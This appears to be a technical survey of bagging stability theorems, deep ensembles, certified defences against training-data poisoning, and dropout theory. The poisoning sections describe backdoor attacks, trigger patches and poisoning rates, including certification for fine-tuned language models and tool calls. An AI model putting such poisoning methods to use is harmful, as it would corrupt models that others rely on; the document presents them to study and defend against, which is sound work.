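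δε² ≥ (1/4n) × [ p/(1 − p) + q/(1 − p)² ].

Here −q is the covariance between one example being in a bag and another being in it. Because q is at most p(1 − p)/(n − 1), the following simpler condition is enough:

δε² ≥ p / [4(n − 1)(1 − p)].

The theorem holds however unstable the base model is, even if the examples are dependent or come from different populations and an adversary chooses x. But it requires bounded predictions, a resampling scheme that treats all examples alike, and base models that depend only on their own bag and random seed. The last requirement is easy to break by accident. Breiman's tests, for example, used the complete training set to decide how far to prune each tree, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

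For n = 500 and bags of 250 different examples, p is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 1/1,996, or about 0.0005. With δ = 0.05, ε is 0.10, so at most 25 of the 500 examples can move the prediction by more than 0.10 when removed. The next table gives the figures for other bag sizes.

| Bag (n = 500) | p | At most 5% of examples move the prediction by more than | At most 1% move it by more than | No example moves it by more than |
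|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, without replacement | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 250, without replacement | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 500, with replacement | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 450, without replacement | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Smaller bags give stronger guarantees, but each model then learns from less data and will often be less accurate.

The bound cannot be improved much without knowing more about the base model. For n = 500 and half-size bags, Soloff and colleagues construct a base model for which 26 examples each change the bagged prediction by at least 0.075, while the theorem allows 25 examples to change it by 0.10.

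Real ensembles have finitely many models, which weakens the guarantee. With B models, ε increases by √((2/B) ln(4/δ′)) and δ increases by δ′, for any choice of δ′. With δ′ = 0.05, the addition to ε is 0.03 for 10,000 models, 0.13 for 500 and 0.42 for 50. Fifty trees may be plenty for accuracy but are far too few for a useful guarantee of this kind.

If predictions lie between a and b instead of 0 and 1, ε scales with b − a. For unbounded predictions, one can clip each model's output to the range of the observed responses, which adds at most 2/n to δ. *Stability via resampling* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) extended the guarantee to other outputs, including lists of probabilities and whole fitted functions. With Euclidean distance, the guarantee does not weaken as the number of coordinates grows.

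### The logistic regression experiment

Soloff and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with 500 examples and 200 features, using logistic regression with a very weak penalty on large weights. They removed each example in turn and recorded the change in the predicted probability for a new input. They then repeated the test with the average prediction of 10,000 regressions, each fitted to a bag of 250 examples. The single regression far exceeded the theorem's limit, while the bagged version stayed within it.

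With 1,000 examples, the single regression was stable. Bagging was about equally stable, even though each bag contained only 500 examples, the size at which the single regression had been unstable. As in the first case, single regression trees were very unstable, while the bagged version stayed within the limit. A small neural network exceeded the limit only slightly, and bagging made it more stable.

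The theorem already guaranteed the bagged results, apart from the effect of using a finite number of bags. The experiment tells us more about the base models, because it shows that ordinary methods can fall well short of that guarantee.

Bagging does not require testing whether a training procedure is already stable. Testing first and bagging only the procedures that fail would be impractical, according to a result by Kim and Barber (2023) that Soloff and colleagues cite. The result applies to tests that treat the procedure as a black box and wrongly declare an unstable procedure stable at most 5% of the time. If the available data set is only as large as the training set in question, and δ is 0.05, such a test can recognise a truly stable procedure at most 5.3% of the time.

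### Why the proof works

Write y(r) for the prediction of a model trained on bag r, and y for the average over all bags. Removing example i from the data leaves exactly the bags that did not contain it, so the new prediction y₋ᵢ is the average of y(r) over those bags. A short calculation gives

y − y₋ᵢ = Cov( y(r), 1[i in r] ) / (1 − p),

where 1[i in r] equals 1 if the bag contains example i and 0 otherwise. An example therefore affects the bagged prediction only to the extent that its presence in a bag is correlated with that bag's prediction.

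In Bernoulli subbagging, the n indicators are independent. A single random quantity cannot be strongly correlated with many independent ones, because its squared correlations with them add up to at most 1. Since y(r) lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4. Each indicator has variance p(1 − p). Putting these together gives

Σ (y − y₋ᵢ)² ≤ p / [4(1 − p)].

The right-hand side does not depend on n. With half-size bags, the squared changes in the prediction sum to at most 0.25. One example could reach this limit by moving the prediction by 0.5, or 25 examples could reach it by moving the prediction by 0.1 each. If more than a fraction δ of the examples moved the prediction by more than ε, the sum would exceed nδε², and comparing this with the right-hand side gives the theorem. For subbagging with a fixed bag size, a small correction for the dependence between indicators changes n to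 n − 1.

### What the theorem leaves out

Stable predictions are not necessarily accurate. A model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly stable but has learned nothing, and averaging keeps any systematic error that the base models share. Labels can also be unstable when probabilities are stable, since a small drop from 0.52 to 0.49 changes the label if the threshold is 0.5.

Soloff and colleagues use a memorising model to show that a single example can still change a bagged prediction substantially. The model predicts 1 if x appears among its training inputs and 0 otherwise. If x appears exactly once in the data and each bag contains half the data, the bagged prediction is 0.5, and removing that example lowers it to 0. A guarantee that covers arbitrary base models therefore cannot limit the worst-case change to less than p, the fraction of the data in each bag. To ensure that no example moves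 the prediction by more than 0.05, bags can contain at most 5% of the data.

The same model's bagged prediction drops from 0.5 to 0 if x moves by any amount, however small. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only compares predictions at the same x from two training sets. Bagging can therefore provide the stability that the theorem guarantees without any robustness to input perturbations.

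The theorem also covers only the removal of a single example. An attacker who poisons many examples may be able to combine their effects, and a guarantee against that needs a separate argument.

Even where average-case stability is the right property, using it can require a lot of data. The jackknife, for example, builds prediction intervals from models' errors on examples left out of their training. For some unstable procedures, these intervals never contain the true value. If the procedure is (ε, δ)-stable and the examples are independent draws from one population, widening the interval by ε on each side and aiming for the stricter error rate α − 2√δ ensures that the interval misses the true value with probability at most α. For α = 10%, a stricter target of 5% and ε = 0.05, δ must be 0.000625, and the theorem requires about 160,000 examples with half-size bags.

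### Deep networks usually do better without bags

Bagging can worsen ensembles of neural networks, even though networks, like trees, are unstable. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains every network on all the data, varies only the random seed, and recommends five networks by default. Adding bagging made the results worse. The paper's explanation is that training a network can end in many different solutions, so random starts already make the networks differ, while bagging leaves each one with fewer distinct examples.

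Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, compared the two approaches on seven combinations of data set and network. The ensemble columns give accuracy after tuning each member's weight on held-out data. For the seed-only ensembles, equal weights did almost as well.

| Task and network | Best single network | Bagged ensemble | Seed-only ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
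| Film reviews, CNN-LSTM | 85.3% | 86.9% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.8% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.1% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 74.5% | 77.1% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 79.8% | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| Retinal photographs, ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 89.4% | 91.1% |

The seed-only ensemble was more accurate every time. In two rows the bagged ensemble did slightly worse than the best single network. These results fit Jain and Bates's finding that changing the seed altered networks' predictions more than resampling the data did.

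However, the theorem's stability guarantee doesn't cover seed-only ensembles. Every network trains on every example, so p is 1 and the bound, which contains p/(1 − p), becomes infinite. An infinite bound doesn't mean that these ensembles are unstable.

Leaving a little data out of each bag would restore the guarantee in principle. With 50,000 training images and bags containing 90% of them, at most 5% of the images could, if removed individually, change an infinitely large ensemble's prediction by more than 0.03. But with ten networks, the correction for a finite ensemble adds 0.94, which makes the bound useless for probabilities. Reducing the correction to 0.03 would take roughly 9,700 networks, so for deep learning the number of models is a bigger obstacle than the lost data.

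Recent applications still rely mainly on different random seeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten networks that differ only in their seeds. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (Barkov et al., 2025) comes closer to bagging in soil mapping, where data are scarce. Each network trains on 80% of the training data, and the remaining 20%, which differs between networks, is used to decide when to stop training, so the ensemble as a whole still learns from every example. This resembles subbagging with p = 0.8, but the stability theorem does not directly apply, because the held-out examples still influence the network through the stopping time.

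Ensembles also tend to be more accurate than their members when test data come from a different population than the training data (distribution shift). Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether this is a special benefit of combining models. Among single networks, accuracy on shifted images closely follows accuracy on ordinary test images. Ensembles of four networks followed almost the same trend line, with fitted coefficients at most 1% apart. Their advantage on shifted data was about what their higher ordinary accuracy would predict.

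In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly the same Brier score (a squared error for predicted probabilities, where lower is better). Both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. The two approaches also tended to improve predictions on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

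These ensembles trained each network with a different random seed rather than on a different bootstrap sample, and Abe and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to methods such as random forests, which combine bagged trees. They also note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. Ensembling dependably improves a given network, but a larger network may be just as robust to distribution shift.

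## Bagging as a defence against altered training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data by inserting, deleting or changing examples. An attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, plant a backdoor, or force a wrong answer on one chosen input. Many defences try to find and remove the altered examples, but attackers who know how a filter works can often get past it.

Bagging can limit the effect of altered training examples without identifying them. If each base model trains on a small part of the data, a few altered examples affect only a few models, which the rest can outvote. The certificates below cover any combination of changes up to a stated number, whereas the stability theorem for bagging covers the removal of one example.

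### Why the bags must be small

Suppose an attacker alters 100 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, and each bag consists of 100 random draws with replacement. One draw misses the altered images with probability 1 − 1/600, so a bag misses them with probability (1 − 1/600)¹⁰⁰, or about 85%. With 1,000 draws per bag, this falls to 19%. With 60,000 draws, the usual size of a bootstrap sample, practically every bag contains altered images, so bagging in its usual form offers almost no protection of this kind.

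### Counting votes with disjoint partitions

The simplest certificate comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method gives each example to exactly one model:

1. Compute a number from the example's own content (a hash), and use it to assign the example to one of k partitions.
2. Train one model on each partition.
3. Let the models vote, and settle ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed order.

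Each example's partition must depend only on the example itself. If one dealt out the examples in list order, inserting one at the top would move all the others to different partitions.

Suppose 250 models vote 150 to 100 for "cat" over "dog". Inserting or deleting one example changes one partition and therefore at most one model. In the worst case that model switches from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the 50-vote gap by two. It therefore takes at least 25 such changes to tie the vote and 26 to put "dog" ahead. The prediction is safe against any 25 insertions or deletions if "cat" wins ties, and against any 24 if "dog" does.

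In general, with v₁ votes for the winner and v₂ for a rival, the certificate is

(v₁ − v₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the smallest result applies.

Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one partition and the new version may enter another. The vote of 150 to 100 is therefore safe against 12 replacements under either tie rule, but 13 could overturn it. If an example's partition doesn't depend on its label, changing only the label affects just one model, so an attacker must change more examples to overturn the vote.

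This certificate has no probability of error and requires no assumption about where the data came from. It also works if the data set is already poisoned. If at most 25 insertions and deletions separate it from the clean version, and "cat" wins ties, the clean data would have produced the same answer.

Training must be reproducible, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seed for each partition. The models must also share nothing that depends on the poisoned data. Levine and Feizi adapted existing code that rescaled the images using averages over the whole training set, which would have let one altered image affect every model, so they computed the averages separately for each partition.

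### The price in accuracy

A certificate from k models can cover at most k/2 changes, so a large certificate needs many models. But with more partitions, each model has less training data. The next table shows this tradeoff in Levine and Feizi's results. "Median certificate" is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of all test images are correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Partitions | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
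|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

Handwritten digits are easy enough that the majority vote of 3,000 models, each trained on about two images per digit, is still correct 93% of the time. Photographs are much harder. With 50 partitions, the vote is correct on only 70% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 95% for a ResNet-18 trained normally on all the data, and the median certificate is nine changes. Using more partitions lowers both figures because the weaker models no longer agree by a wide margin. With 1,000 partitions, the vote is wrong more than half the time even without an attack, so there is no median certificate.

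For comparison, Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 by replacing 250 images, or 0.5% of the total. Each replacement counts as two changes, so the attack made 500 changes, while an ensemble of 50 models can certify at most 25.

The results are far better if the attacker can change only labels. The method then assumes the images are clean, so all the models can share features learned from them without labels, and need labels only for the last step. With 1,000 partitions of 50 labels each, this version reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

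### Random bags

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derives a certificate for bags drawn at random with replacement. The certificate is computed from the size n of the data set, the number k of draws per bag, a lower bound p₁ on the probability that a model trained on a random bag predicts the winning label, and an upper bound p₂ on the probability that it predicts the runner-up.

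If an attacker modifies r examples, a bag misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ. In the worst case, every other bag switches from the winner to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ] < p₁ − p₂,

apart from a negligible rounding term. For n = 60,000, k = 100, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, this allows 63 modified examples. Bags of 1,000 draws would allow only 6. Insertions and deletions have their own formulas, which allow 109 and 133 examples here. Unlike Levine and Feizi, Jia and colleagues count a modified example as one change, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

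There are too many possible bags (nᵏ) to compute the probabilities exactly, so Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models, count their votes and calculate bounds that allow for sampling error. They set the confidence level so that the chance of even one wrong certificate among all 10,000 test images is at most 0.1%. At this level, p₁ is only about 0.982 even if all 1,000 models agree on an image, and it would be about 0.69 with 50 models in full agreement. If the bounds for the top two labels overlap, the method gives no answer.

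They also proved that the certificate is tight under mild conditions on p₁ and p₂. For any larger number of altered examples, some training procedure consistent with the same p₁ and p₂ can be given a poisoned data set on which the originally predicted class loses or ties the vote. A stronger certificate therefore has to use information about the base model.

On MNIST, with bags of 100 draws, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 altered examples. This means that at least 91.1% of the test images are classified correctly whichever 100 training examples the attacker inserts, deletes or modifies, subject to the 0.1% chance of error. On an easier task with only the digits 1 and 7, its certified accuracy was 96.95% against 50 altered examples, compared with 0% for three earlier methods.

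### Hash bagging and certifying many predictions at once

With a limited number of random bags, some examples appear in many more bags than others. Among 100 bags of 500 images from CIFAR-10, the average image is in one bag, but by chance roughly 25 of the 50,000 images are in six or more. An attacker who changes ten well-chosen images can therefore alter the training data of more than half of the models.

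Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, prevent this with hash bagging. One hash function divides the data into disjoint bags, as in Levine and Feizi's method. If that does not give enough models of the desired bag size, a second hash function divides the same data again. For example, two hash functions can produce 100 bags of about 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Each insertion or deletion then affects at most two of the 100 models. Overlapping bags add flexibility but not robustness. In their tests, certified robustness was highest when the bags used each training example exactly once, and declined slightly when the bags overlapped.

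They also addressed a pessimistic assumption in the earlier certificates, which treat each prediction separately, as if the attacker could prepare a different poisoned data set for every test image. The attacker actually has to use the same poisoned data set for all of them. Suppose three models classify three images, and each image gets two correct votes and one wrong one, with a different model wrong each time. An attacker who can control one model can overturn any single prediction, so none of the three can be certified on its own. But whichever model the attacker controls was already wrong on one image, where the other two models still outvote it, so at least one of the three predictions stays correct.

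Finding the largest number of predictions that an attacker can change together is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Chen and colleagues divide the test images into small groups, solve each group, and add up the results. The total may be higher than the true maximum, but it is never lower.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 100 models, each trained on about 500 images. Accuracy without an attack was 62.5%. A replacement counts as two changes.

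| Changes | Random bags, Jia and colleagues' certificate | Random bags, exact count for these 100 bags | Hash bags, each image separately | Hash bags, images together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 18.8% | 54.0% | 55.7% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 0% | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| 25 | 3.6% | 0% | 23.2% | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the hash bags, and certifying the images together adds two or three percentage points. Jia and colleagues' certificate stays above zero at ten changes because it applies to an ideal vote over all possible bags, in which no image is over-represented. The certificate would give better results with the 1,000 models it was designed for.

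### Larger data sets and real attacks

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested disjoint partitions on a small-image version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.53% with a single network to 35.92% with three partitions and 18.29% with sixteen, even though sixteen models can certify a prediction against at most eight changes to the training data.

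Training all sixteen models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network, because each model trains on a fraction of the data and can be smaller. Classifying 50,000 images with them was slower, taking 78 seconds instead of 14.

Partitions can also help beyond the certified limit, because an attacker usually needs more than one bad example to control a model. Wang and Feizi put a black square on randomly chosen training images, relabelled them as one target class, and measured how often adding the square to test images produced that class.

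| Trigger | Poisoned images | Success, single network | Success, 16 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.49% | 99.00% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 2.13% |

Their explanation is that a network needs a certain number of poisoned images to learn a trigger, and partitioning gives each network fewer of them. A single-pixel trigger is hard to learn, so the protection lasts longer. These measurements cover only one simple attack, on an ensemble too inaccurate for most uses.

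Like the stability theorem, these certificates do not cover changes to the test input. If an altered input fools most of the models, the ensemble can give a wrong answer with a wide, certified margin. Backdoors are a partial exception because they need poisoned training data. If the ensemble would have classified an image with the trigger correctly after clean training, and the vote gap is large enough, the poisoning cannot change that classification. Protection against altered inputs in general requires other methods, such as voting over noisy copies of the input.

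### Later certificates

Several refinements keep the same argument. Finite Aggregation lets the bags overlap in a structured way, and Run-off Election adds a second round of voting between the leading classes. Temporal Aggregation divides the data by when it was collected, which limits the influence of attackers who were active only briefly or started late.

There may be little left to gain from such changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the data set divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If so, partitioning is already optimal up to a constant factor, provided the base models learn from as few examples as possible. The conjecture has not been proved in general, but it fits the results on CIFAR-10, where shared features improved the certificates far more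 than any change to the voting did.

The constant factor can still matter. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels it would take to control each model, rather than assuming that one is enough. They then find the fewest changes that would overturn the vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the winner also wins ties. The attacker must switch four models, so the ordinary certificate covers three changed labels. If switching each model takes at least 40 changed labels, the new certificate covers 159.

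On CIFAR-10, ten partitions certified this way tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median, than 1,000 partitions with the ordinary certificate. Heavy partitioning therefore looks less necessary, but the method covers only changed labels. The main results are also for idealised networks with infinitely wide layers, whose training reduces to a simpler problem with an exact solution. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use an existing method with much looser bounds.

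*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partitioning to networks of linked items, where the examples are not independent. The vote count does not require independence, only that each label or link belongs to one partition and that altering other labels or links cannot move it to a different partition. The method assigns links by the features of the items they connect, so it has to assume that those features have not been altered.

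Language models pose a different difficulty because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and changing an early token changes everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means poisoning cannot change the text, and validity means it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Producing a particular output usually takes more poisoned examples than just changing the text. If 100 models vote 60, 30 and 10 for three possible tokens, and the leader wins ties, switching 16 votes can replace the leader with the runner-up, but making the third token win takes 26.

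Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of a model's calls to external tools against changes to as much as 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability for stretches of eight tokens. In tests with backdoor attacks, partitioning reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The certificates cover the data used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts an existing model, but not the much larger body of text the model first learned from. Every model in the ensemble must also run for each token. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantees.

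## Dropout: what training with random deletions optimises

Dropout trains a single model on all the examples but deletes random features or internal units at every training step, whereas bagging trains each of several models on a different set of examples. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout as a remedy for overfitting, where a network fits its training data closely but does much worse on new examples. A later theorem shows that, for some simple models, dropout also gives the best possible protection against one kind of random input noise.

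### The algorithm

Let δ be the dropout rate. One training step on an example with features x₁, …, x_d works as follows:

1. For each feature, independently draw a multiplier ξⱼ that is 0 with probability δ and 1/(1 − δ) otherwise.
2. Replace each xⱼ with ξⱼxⱼ.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the model's error on the altered example.

Every step uses new multipliers, even for an example seen before. With δ = 0.5, the features (2, 4, 6) might become (4, 0, 12) one time and (0, 8, 12) the next. Dividing by 1 − δ keeps each feature's average value the same, because (1 − δ) × 1/(1 − δ) = 1.

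In a neural network, the same procedure can also delete hidden units, which compute intermediate features from the input, by applying the multipliers to the units' outputs. After training, the full network makes the predictions, with no rescaling. Hinton and colleagues left the surviving units unscaled during training and halved the outgoing weights afterwards, which is equivalent apart from the scale of the weights.

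In the original dropout experiments, training usually deleted half of the hidden units and a fifth of the input pixels. On MNIST, the best published result for a standard network without additional aids was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Deleting hidden units reduced this to about 130 errors, and deleting pixels as well reduced it to about 110. On ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, dropout in one layer cut the error from 48.6% to 42.4%. All these figures are for unperturbed test data.

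### Units that cannot rely on one another

Hinton and colleagues argued that dropout works by preventing co-adaptation. In an ordinary network, a hidden unit may be useful only because certain other units correct its mistakes, and corrections that work on the training data may fail on new examples. Dropout removes each hidden unit half the time, so every unit has to learn something useful by itself.

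Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, analysed a special case of dropout training mathematically. A small "teacher" network produces labels with added random noise, and a "student" network with one hidden layer learns from them. The inputs are normally distributed, each training example is used only once, and the output weights are fixed in most of the analysis. In the limit of infinitely many input dimensions, a set of differential equations describes training exactly.

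When a student network with two units learns from a teacher network with one, each student unit learns the teacher's weights plus some error. Without dropout, the two units train together on the same examples and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. Dropout often trains them separately, so their errors are less alike and partly cancel. Each unit matches the teacher less closely because it gets fewer updates, but the network as a whole is more accurate. Bagging also improves accuracy by making its models' errors less correlated.

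The best dropout rate was close to zero when the labels had no noise, and it rose with the noise level. When the student network had as many units as the teacher and learned in small steps, a dropout rate above some threshold prevented the student's units from specialising in different parts of the task.

### An approximate average of many networks

Hinton and colleagues also described dropout as a computationally efficient way to average many networks. A network with N hidden units has 2^N possible subnetworks, one for each choice of which units to keep, and every training step adjusts one of them.

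For a network with one hidden layer of N units and a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, halving the weights gives exactly the average score over all 2^N subnetworks. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the subnetworks' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, if one subnetwork gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Their geometric mean is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75, while the ordinary average of the probabilities is 0.70.

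In networks with more layers, halving the weights only approximates the geometric mean (*Maxout Networks*, 2013). Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues checked the approximation on networks with 20 hidden units, small enough to run all 2²⁰ (about a million) subnetworks (*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, 2013). Across seven two-class tasks with 50 networks each, they found no statistically significant difference in test error between the halved weights and the exact geometric mean. Using the ordinary average instead changed the error by at most 0.75 percentage points.

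Dropout resembles bagging less closely during training, because its subnetworks share weights, whereas bagged models have separate ones. Most subnetworks are also never sampled for a training step. One of Hinton and colleagues' MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 800 units, which gives more than 10⁴⁸¹ subnetworks. Training made 3,000 passes through 60,000 images, so it could sample at most 180 million of them.

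Sharing weights seems to help accuracy. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks on bootstrap samples of MNIST, each with its own fixed set of deleted units. The ensemble's test error was 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. The comparison somewhat favours dropout, because they tuned the training settings for it and 360 networks are a tiny fraction of the possible subnetworks.

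A variant called dropout boosting was designed to test whether the noise alone explains dropout's benefit. It deletes units in the same way, but each step improves the prediction of the whole ensemble instead of the current subnetwork's own prediction. On average it did no better than ordinary training without dropout, so random deletions are not enough. Each subnetwork also has to be trained to predict well by itself.

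However, bagging's guarantees do not apply to dropout, because the subnetworks share weights. The stability theorem requires each base model to depend only on its own bag and random seed, and the poisoning certificates require a changed example to affect only a few models. With dropout, one example can change weights that nearly every subnetwork uses.

### Linear regression: a scaled ridge penalty

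For linear regression, one can calculate the effect of the deletions exactly. Take an example with target y and a model that predicts Σ βⱼxⱼ. Under dropout noise the prediction becomes Σ βⱼxⱼξⱼ. Since each multiplier averages 1, the average prediction does not change. The variance of a multiplier is 1/(1 − δ) − 1 = δ/(1 − δ), and the multipliers are independent, so the expected squared error is

(y − Σ βⱼxⱼ)² + [δ/(1 − δ)] × Σ βⱼ²xⱼ².

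The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the second penalises large weights. Summed over the training set, the second term is a ridge penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the sum of that feature's squared values. The predictions therefore don't depend on the units of measurement. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres makes its values 100 times larger and its fitted weight 100 times smaller, so the penalty stays the same.

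Suppose two features both equal the target, which is either +1 or −1. With δ = 0.5, the expected squared error is (1 − β₁ − β₂)² + β₁² + β₂².

| Weights | Squared error without noise | Expected squared error under dropout noise |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/9 | 1/3 |

The first two rows have the same loss under ordinary least squares, because both fit the data perfectly. Dropout training spreads the weight over both features, so that losing one of them matters less. It also shrinks the total weight to 2/3, because the surviving features are doubled and a smaller weight reduces the overshoot. The best weights under dropout noise are therefore (1/3, 1/3).

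The ridge formula describes the loss averaged over all possible deletions, but training uses one random deletion at a time. In *Dropout Regularization Versus l2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) found that the relationship to ridge regression is more subtle in this case, because the random deletions interact with the steps of gradient descent. The equivalent penalty also depends on the type of model. For networks with one hidden layer, averaging over the deletions leads to a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours solutions that use few independent directions, according to the literature review in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024).

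### Logistic regression: a penalty that may level off

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived an approximate penalty for logistic regression:

½ × [δ/(1 − δ)] × Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²βⱼ²

Here xᵢⱼ is feature j of example i, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that the label is 1. An example adds little to the penalty if the model is confident about its label, and a weight adds nothing to the penalty on examples where its feature is zero. Dropout therefore allows large weights on rare but informative features, such as an unusual word that reveals a document's topic.

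Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative features, each present in only 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always present. With 75 training examples, the model trained with dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that contained some of the informative features, compared with 66% for the model trained with a ridge penalty. Over all test examples, dropout's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 55% compared with 53%.

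The exact penalty can behave quite differently from a ridge penalty. Helmbold and Long (2014) proved in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* that, in linear classification, the dropout penalty can stay bounded however large the weights become, and can fall as a weight moves away from zero. For a logistic model with a single feature equal to 1 and δ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.10 at a weight of 1, 0.23 at 2 and 0.33 at 4, and it never exceeds 0.35. A ridge penalty would grow sixteenfold between weights of 1 and 4. Dropout therefore does not reliably keep weights small, which is what would limit the effect of a worst-case input change on a linear score.

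### The worst independent noise

*Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) describes training as a game between a statistician, who chooses the model's weights, and an opponent called nature, who adds noise to the features to maximise the expected loss. The models are generalised linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the observed answer.

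Nature multiplies each feature by a random number and may choose its distribution freely, subject to three conditions:

- the multiplier lies between 0 and 1/(1 − δ)
- its average is 1
- it is independent of the other multipliers, of the features and of the correct answer

With δ = 0.5, for example, the noise could leave a feature unchanged, multiply it by a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, or, as in dropout, delete it half the time and double it otherwise.

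The theorem states that, whatever the weights are, dropout noise causes the highest expected loss of any noise nature can choose. Training on the average loss under dropout noise therefore minimises the worst-case expected loss. Seeing the weights first would not let nature cause a higher expected loss.

The proof relies on the loss being a convex function of each multiplier, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never lies below the graph. Moving probability from a value inside the allowed range to the two ends, while keeping the average the same, can therefore never reduce the expected loss. The worst distribution uses only the end values, 0 and 1/(1 − δ), and the probability of 0 must be δ for the average to be 1. Repeating this for each feature in turn gives dropout noise.

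In the two-feature example with weights (1/3, 1/3), the expected squared error is 0.11 without noise, 0.19 with multipliers drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, and 0.33 with dropout noise.

This bounds the model's loss on new data generated by applying noise to the training examples. If the noise satisfies the three conditions, the expected loss is at most the average training loss under dropout noise. The bound holds for any number of examples, even if the statistical model is wrong. In logistic regression, each misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so if the average dropout loss is 0.1, the expected error rate on such data is at most about 14%.

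The bound covers only noisy copies of the training examples. New examples from the population are generally not rescaled versions of old ones, so they need a separate argument. The theorem also assumes that training minimises the exact average over all deletions. With d features there are 2^d possible deletions per example, so in practice training has to sample them.

### Extension to hidden units

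Blanchet and colleagues extended the result to a network with one hidden layer. If the noise can affect only the hidden units' outputs, the theorem applies directly, because the output layer is a generalised linear model whose features are those outputs. The same holds for noise on the last hidden layer of a deeper network.

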